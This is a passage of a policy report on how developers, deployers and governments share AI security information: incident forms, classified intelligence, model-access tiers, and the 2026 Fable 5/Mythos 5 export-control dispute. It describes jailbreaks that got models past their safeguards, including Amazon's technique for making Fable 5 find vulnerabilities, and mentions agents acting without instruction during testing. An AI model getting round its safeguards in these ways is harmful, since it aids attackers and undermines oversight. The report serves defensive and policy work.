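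Cleaning doesn't make all material legal to share. A researcher who finds that an image generator produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by keeping or sending the evidence. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison, only the AI Incident Database's form includes guidance on this, though Google sends such cases to a separate legal channel. Their own system, FLARE-AI, has reporters state at the start whether a report involves such material. If it does, the form directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report.

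### Reputation

A company that reports an attack looks less safe than a competitor that stays silent. The Linux Foundation, in a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, says organisations often investigate AI incidents internally and don't share the lessons. SAFE's draft is meant to change this by keeping reports confidential and focusing on learning instead of blame.

Anonymous reporting is the obvious remedy, but only 3 of the 12 forms surveyed allow it, and it works badly in a small group. The Forum's agreement has six members, so a description of the model's tools or safeguards may be enough for the other five to guess whose model it is. A larger body with neutral staff could protect the sender's identity better, because the staff could check the report with the sender and then pass on a version that could have come from any of 50 companies.

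Musser and colleagues raised the related problem that many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack on an AI system and may have little incentive to acquire it. A company can avoid having embarrassing attacks to report by never looking for them. Keeping reports confidential won't change that, but a customer's contract could require the company to monitor for attacks and report what it finds.

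### Free-riding

The sender pays to prepare a record, but everyone else gets the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer spends $5,000 in staff time to clean and send one, and the warning saves nine other insurers $2,000 each. The group gains $13,000 overall, but the sender loses $5,000. If all ten insurers decide not to send records for this reason, each misses the savings from the others' warnings.

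Gekker and colleagues recommend measures that other industries use, including membership fees, expected contributions, and access that depends on reporting. A strict quota could backfire, because a member that had seen no attacks that quarter would send trivia to keep its access. The Forum already warns that material without context or clear relevance wastes recipients' time. Fees seem better if they pay for staff who clean and format the records. If that cut the sender's cost from $5,000 to $500, one useful warning a year from another member would more than cover the remaining cost.

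### Incompatible forms

A single jailbreak can work on several developers' models, and the person who finds it has to tell each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues heard from several researchers in this position who didn't know where to start. The 12 reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Some accept only security flaws, some only incidents, and some everything. OpenAI has two forms that can cover the same problem. Google's programme for AI flaws defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three. The forms also sort harms into different categories, so nobody can simply combine the reports they collect.

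FLARE-AI is meant to replace this work with one form. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model involved. The reporter can download the file or have the system send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

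FLARE-AI's design is sensible, but there is little evidence yet of what it achieves. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and suggested improvements, and several organisations have promised to connect to the system. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether more people report flaws or developers fix them sooner. They also leave for later the flaws that spread from one company's model to another's product, which would matter most to the insurer. Their form covers more kinds of information than any of the other 12, but they wrote the criteria for that comparison. FLARE-AI also doesn't format reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report still has to do so separately.

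### The danger that someone reuses a shared attack

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually keeps the details private until the maker has issued a patch. Publishing them after that does limited harm to anyone who installs updates. Companies may never issue a comparable patch for a jailbreak or planted instruction. Musser and colleagues expected companies to keep running AI systems with known weaknesses, because retraining a model is expensive and may not remove the problem. A shared attack could therefore keep working for as long as the model is in service.

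With a large collection of working attacks, the gang trying to steal the insurer's data could skip months of experiments. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store would attract attackers and that people could abuse a system for distributing reports. FLARE-AI keeps no copies on its own servers for this reason, but every recipient still has a copy. Gekker and colleagues say that an organization that shares attack data should protect its own systems as a high-value target. The Frontier Model Forum intends to share some of its tools only with a restricted group because they are too sensitive to publish.

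Sharing attack data in levels reduces the risk further. A wide group gets a description of the attack and the log pattern that reveals it, while only people who need the working text to test a defence get it. But small deployers are usually in the wide group, although they have the fewest staff to work out the missing details.

The value of keeping an attack secret depends on who already has it. If the insurer found the planted instruction in a real claimant's email, at least one attacker knows it works, and withholding it from other insurers mainly keeps defenders ignorant. If the insurer's own testers invented the instruction, perhaps nobody else has it. The insurer should then send the text only to the developer and give other insurers only the description, unless somebody starts using the attack.

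## Sharing classified information and access to models

Governments classify some of the most useful information about attackers, so sharing groups can't distribute it. Developers hold unreleased models and records of customers' conversations that officials can't normally examine without the developers' help. Each side therefore writes its threat model without relevant information that the other holds.

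### What governments know and can't easily pass on

Intelligence agencies intercept messages and recruit informants, so they may learn of a plan to steal a model's weights before the attempt begins. A developer usually sees only what reaches its own systems, and court cases come too late to prevent the theft. Gekker and colleagues mention two cases that became public. North Korean agents took remote IT jobs at American companies under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

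The gap is wider for biological and nuclear weapons than for cyber attacks. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, notes that cyber attacks are common and that companies already have ways to exchange reports of them. Demonstrated cases of biological misuse are rare, and agencies' information about the people attempting it is highly classified. She cites a benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but it measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. To judge the danger, a developer would also need to know what hostile weapons programmes still can't do.

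An official who wants to warn a developer can't simply send an email, because disclosing classified material without authority is a crime. A warning may also expose its source. If an agency reports that a gang plans to bribe a particular engineer, and the developer moves the engineer to other work the next day, the gang may work out who informed on it.

The agency that collected the information usually decides who else may see it, a rule known as originator control. If an American agency bases a warning on a report from a British informant, it needs British consent before sharing the warning with a company in California.

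The company may also have nobody who can legally receive the warning. It needs a facility clearance for its premises and systems, and each recipient needs a personal clearance. Investigators look into a candidate's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and may use a polygraph. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

Even people with security clearance may be unable to act on the classified information they receive. If a head of security hears in confidence that foreign spies favour a certain recruitment agency, she can't tell an uncleared hiring manager why he should avoid it.

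### What developers know

Developers see how people try to misuse their models. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a series of questions about growing a pathogen, and an intelligence agency knows that the same person has bought laboratory equipment. Neither fact is very alarming alone. Hersman says that to spot such patterns, agencies need fast, consistent reports of suspicious behaviour, with unnecessary personal details removed.

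Anthropic keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that the policy has lost it goodwill.

Developers also know what their next model can do and which of its safeguards are weak. An agency without early access has to plan its defences around the last model released. When deciding what to share, developers have to consider privacy, trade secrets and the risk that officials will respond to a reported weakness by restricting the product.

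### Degrees of access to a model

A government tester can learn more with deeper access, but each step gives a thief or a careless employee more to expose.

| Access | What it lets a tester find | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What any customer could get the product to do | Very little |
| Interface with safeguards off | What the model can do when no filter or trained refusal stops it | Anyone who steals the tester's password gets an unguarded model |
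| Fine-tuning | Whether a little further training brings out dangerous abilities | The test creates a harmful version that somebody has to delete |
| Weights | How the model works internally, and how likely its rarest failures are | A thief who copies the file can keep using the model |
| Training data | Poisoned documents, dangerous material, and test questions the model has already seen | A leak exposes personal data and trade secrets |

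If a model refuses all 100 requests for malicious software sent through the public interface, it may be unable to write the software, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the requests. A tester can tell which explanation is right only by trying the model with the safeguards off. But that test doesn't show how much help a criminal could get from the public product, so a thorough examination needs to test the model both with and without safeguards.

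The hardest choice is whether to give government testers a copy of the model's weights. If the developer's site and the government's site each had an independent 2% chance of theft in a year (an illustrative figure), keeping copies at both would raise the chance of at least one theft to almost 4%. Testing on the developer's computers would avoid the second copy, but the testers would then have to bring any classified test questions to a company that may have no clearance.

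### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Two government bodies do most of this testing: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AISI. AISI's own incidents in July 2026 led it to tighten its tests. In August 2024 CAISI, then under an earlier name, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year CAISI and AISI published joint test reports on a model from each company.

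CyberScoop reports that, for work on biological misuse between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, its internal safety policies and the models it uses for monitoring. It also reports that Anthropic gave both governments access that year to its models at several stages of development and to the classifiers that detect jailbreaks.

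The testers found such a general way around Claude's safeguards that Anthropic rebuilt the whole system instead of patching it. Anthropic concluded that deeper access leads to more sophisticated findings. That is plausible, but it rests on one company's experience, and nobody compared what similar teams missed with different levels of access. The companies also announced these results themselves, so readers know only about the flaws they chose to describe.

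The American body has since become weaker. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that the body has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

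Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, and outsiders will find it hard to tell what is happening as long as the centre publishes no results.

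The centre still issues guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent acts without instruction during training or testing. For example, developers should confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and should notify the government.

### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. The US government and AISI had both helped attack those safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

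Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

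On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A Commerce Department letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval.

The letter used export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. American officials also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

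The government argued that Anthropic had refused to take a real danger seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and declined to fix it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, reports that officials thought Amazon's findings were "proof" of a national security threat. A senior official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

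Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give publicly. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the White House suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Herrera and Nolan repeat a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. SK Telecom, named in some reports as the company, denied any such link. An official who believed a rival state already had access would have had good reason to treat even a small new weakness as urgent.

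Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A spokesperson said officials had never raised China in their talks with the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

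The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. Officials described about 24 hours of persuasion, while a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without notice. Their article dates the government's first contact with the company to Friday 12 June. If that is right, there was time for hours of calls before the letter arrived, but not for a full day.

Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic's view of the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the statement of 12 June hadn't mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but an outside expert seems to have reached a similar view. *Anthropic and White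 House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*, from the Coffman Chronicle, a newsletter relaying The Atlantic, reports that the security specialist Katie Moussouris read the Amazon report and saw ordinary defensive work.

It is still unclear whether officials were right to worry about who was using Mythos. Nobody has published the evidence for Chinese access, and Anthropic can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. The two sides already distrusted each other because they were in court over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision.

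Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), as conditions for lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if it thinks the company has broken these commitments or circumstances have changed.

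### Agreeing on what a jailbreak means

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is now drafting one that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

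Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, because weaker models did the same work. Officials could have tested that claim within hours by giving those models the same prompts. But the scores don't cover who already has access to a model, which may have been the White House's main concern. The companies are also drafting the scale that officials would use to judge the companies' products, so government testers should have a say in it.

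The administration has since tried to make its process more regular. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework for testing these models. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). Keeping it secret protects the test questions but also prevents outsiders from learning which results would lead officials to act. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

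The dispute also gives deployers a reason to include loss of access by order in their threat models. If the insurer's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on a Friday night and stayed off for more than two weeks, although neither the insurer nor any attacker had done anything to cause it. A second model, already tested with the same 400 emails, would have let the insurer keep processing claims. The insurer should also know which of its handlers are foreign nationals, because an order of this kind could bar them from using the service even if it remained available to everyone else.

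### Sharing between governments

The June order covered every foreign national, so on its face it applied to Britain's government testers too. They had helped to test the safeguards, but they would have had to wait for the Commerce Department to approve their access before testing the repair. Sobhan reports that some European politicians called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needs its own AI.

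The main forum for exchange is a network of national AI institutes that first met in November 2024. Its members promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to say what is appropriate. If sharing would bring a benefit, she asks whether the information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could speed up AI development elsewhere or help someone do harm. The answers produce three groups:

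| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once a model is public |
| Don't share with the whole network | Reports of break-ins at developers, results before release, access to unreleased models, weights |

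Thurnherr allows that trusted allies might still exchange material from the last group directly.

The scheme makes sense from London's or Washington's point of view, but other members might object that it withholds what they need most. A country with no large developer can't test an unreleased model itself. If it receives others' test results only after release, its banks may already be exposed to whatever the model can do.

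The argument for withholding is that the institutes depend on the developers' cooperation. France, for example, belongs to the network and is home to Mistral, a competitor of OpenAI. If OpenAI thought its test results would reach Mistral, it might give the British and American institutes only what they could compel it to provide.

Thurnherr says her framework will need frequent revision because the conditions behind it may not last. One has already changed. She treated the British and American institutes as joint leaders, but the American one is now much smaller and no longer publishes. The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

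Governments can also disagree about what a shared result means. Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help with a cyber attack in 2% of attempts. One government might accept that because criminals have other tools, while another might not because its hospitals run old software. Thurnherr thinks each country may reasonably set its own limits, but that countries should use the same evidence when they argue about the likelihood of harm. Shared test methods help with this, though she warns that too much uniformity could leave every institute with the same blind spots.

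Secrecy agreements, cleared staff and compatible rules for handling documents help military allies share classified information and models. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States exchanged AI models during a joint trial of drones and ground vehicles under AUKUS, their defence pact. Governments can arrange such exchanges for models they control, but the weights of Mythos 5 belong to a company, so the American military can't lend them to the British military.

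### Ways to share more

Defence contractors have worked with security clearances for decades, but clearance programmes for AI developers are at an early stage. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked stronger background checks for sensitive staff tenth for cost-effectiveness. Governments could give staff full clearances or run narrower checks, for example on links to foreign intelligence services, that do not entitle them to see classified information. Clearances take time, so they help in a crisis only if the company already has them. A few cleared people at Anthropic could perhaps have examined the evidence about China in June, if officials had been willing to show it.

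The easiest remedy is to write unclassified summaries, which governments have done. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's engineers could see, and they used it to build a filter.

A summary is useful only if it keeps the detail that lets a company act. A recruiter learns nothing new from "Foreign states are targeting AI companies", but can check applicants against "Be suspicious of applicants who avoid video calls and want their laptop sent to a different address", which protects the source equally well. The company still can't judge how reliable the information is, so it may hesitate to spend much money acting on it.

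Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where government and developer staff with security clearances would combine classified intelligence with what companies see in their models. It would concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because she thinks the existing bodies are mainly suited to unclassified or cyber work. She compares the June dispute to a "pickup game" because both sides made up the rules as they went.

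Nobody has built such a centre for AI. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days to arrange partnerships on threat intelligence, joint red teaming, vetting and data-centre security, but it didn't call for a standing body. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others. Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the cybersecurity agency CISA has no visible part in the force.

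Older fusion centres give reason for caution. The United States set up dozens of them after the September 2001 attacks, and a Senate subcommittee reported in 2012 that their intelligence was often late or of poor quality and sometimes endangered civil liberties. An AI centre would handle reports about people who had typed worrying questions, most of whom would probably be students, novelists or researchers. Hersman asks for strong protection of civil liberties. This should include a limit on how long the centre keeps a report that leads nowhere.

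**Secure test sites.** A government site with its own computers would let testers use classified questions on a full copy of a model. Gekker and colleagues suggest the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets. The laboratories' early partnerships with AI companies have focused on science, so this remedy is only partly in place. A site would need to be at least as secure as the developer's own, or it would become the easiest place to steal the model's weights. Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching the highest of RAND's security levels would take at least five years and require government help.

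An agency and a developer can find the email addresses that appear on both their lists without showing each other the lists. Suppose the agency has 500 addresses that it links to a foreign spy service, and the developer has 50 million customers. Both use the same public rule to turn each address into a number. The agency raises its numbers to a secret power *a* and sends them to the developer, which raises them to its own secret power *b* and returns them. The developer also sends its customers' numbers raised to *b*, and the agency raises those to *a*. Because the order of the two steps doesn't matter, an address on both lists ends up as the same number.

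Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. For example, the prime might be 23, the address might become 4, and the secret powers might be 3 for the agency and 5 for the developer. The agency's copy then goes from 4 to 18 to 3, and the developer's goes from 4 to 12 to 3. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the address without the secret power. Google uses a related method to check people's passwords against lists of stolen ones.

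The method finds only exact matches, so it misses a spy who uses a new address. The agency also learns which of its suspects are customers, so the law has to permit it to have that information.

A secure enclave is the more likely tool for testing a model. It is a part of a chip that keeps data encrypted while working on it and can prove which program it is running. The developer would load the weights, the agency would load its questions, and the enclave would output only a score. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked this kind of protection fourth in importance.

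Enclaves do not yet fully solve the problem. Researchers have repeatedly broken them, especially when they had physical access to the hardware, and officials would have to approve the chips for classified material. A developer who receives only a score also learns that something is wrong but not what to fix. Since July 2026, NIST has tried a simpler arrangement in which a testbed evaluates models on data it withholds from developers. Withholding the data stops developers from training on the questions, but whoever runs the test still needs access to the model.
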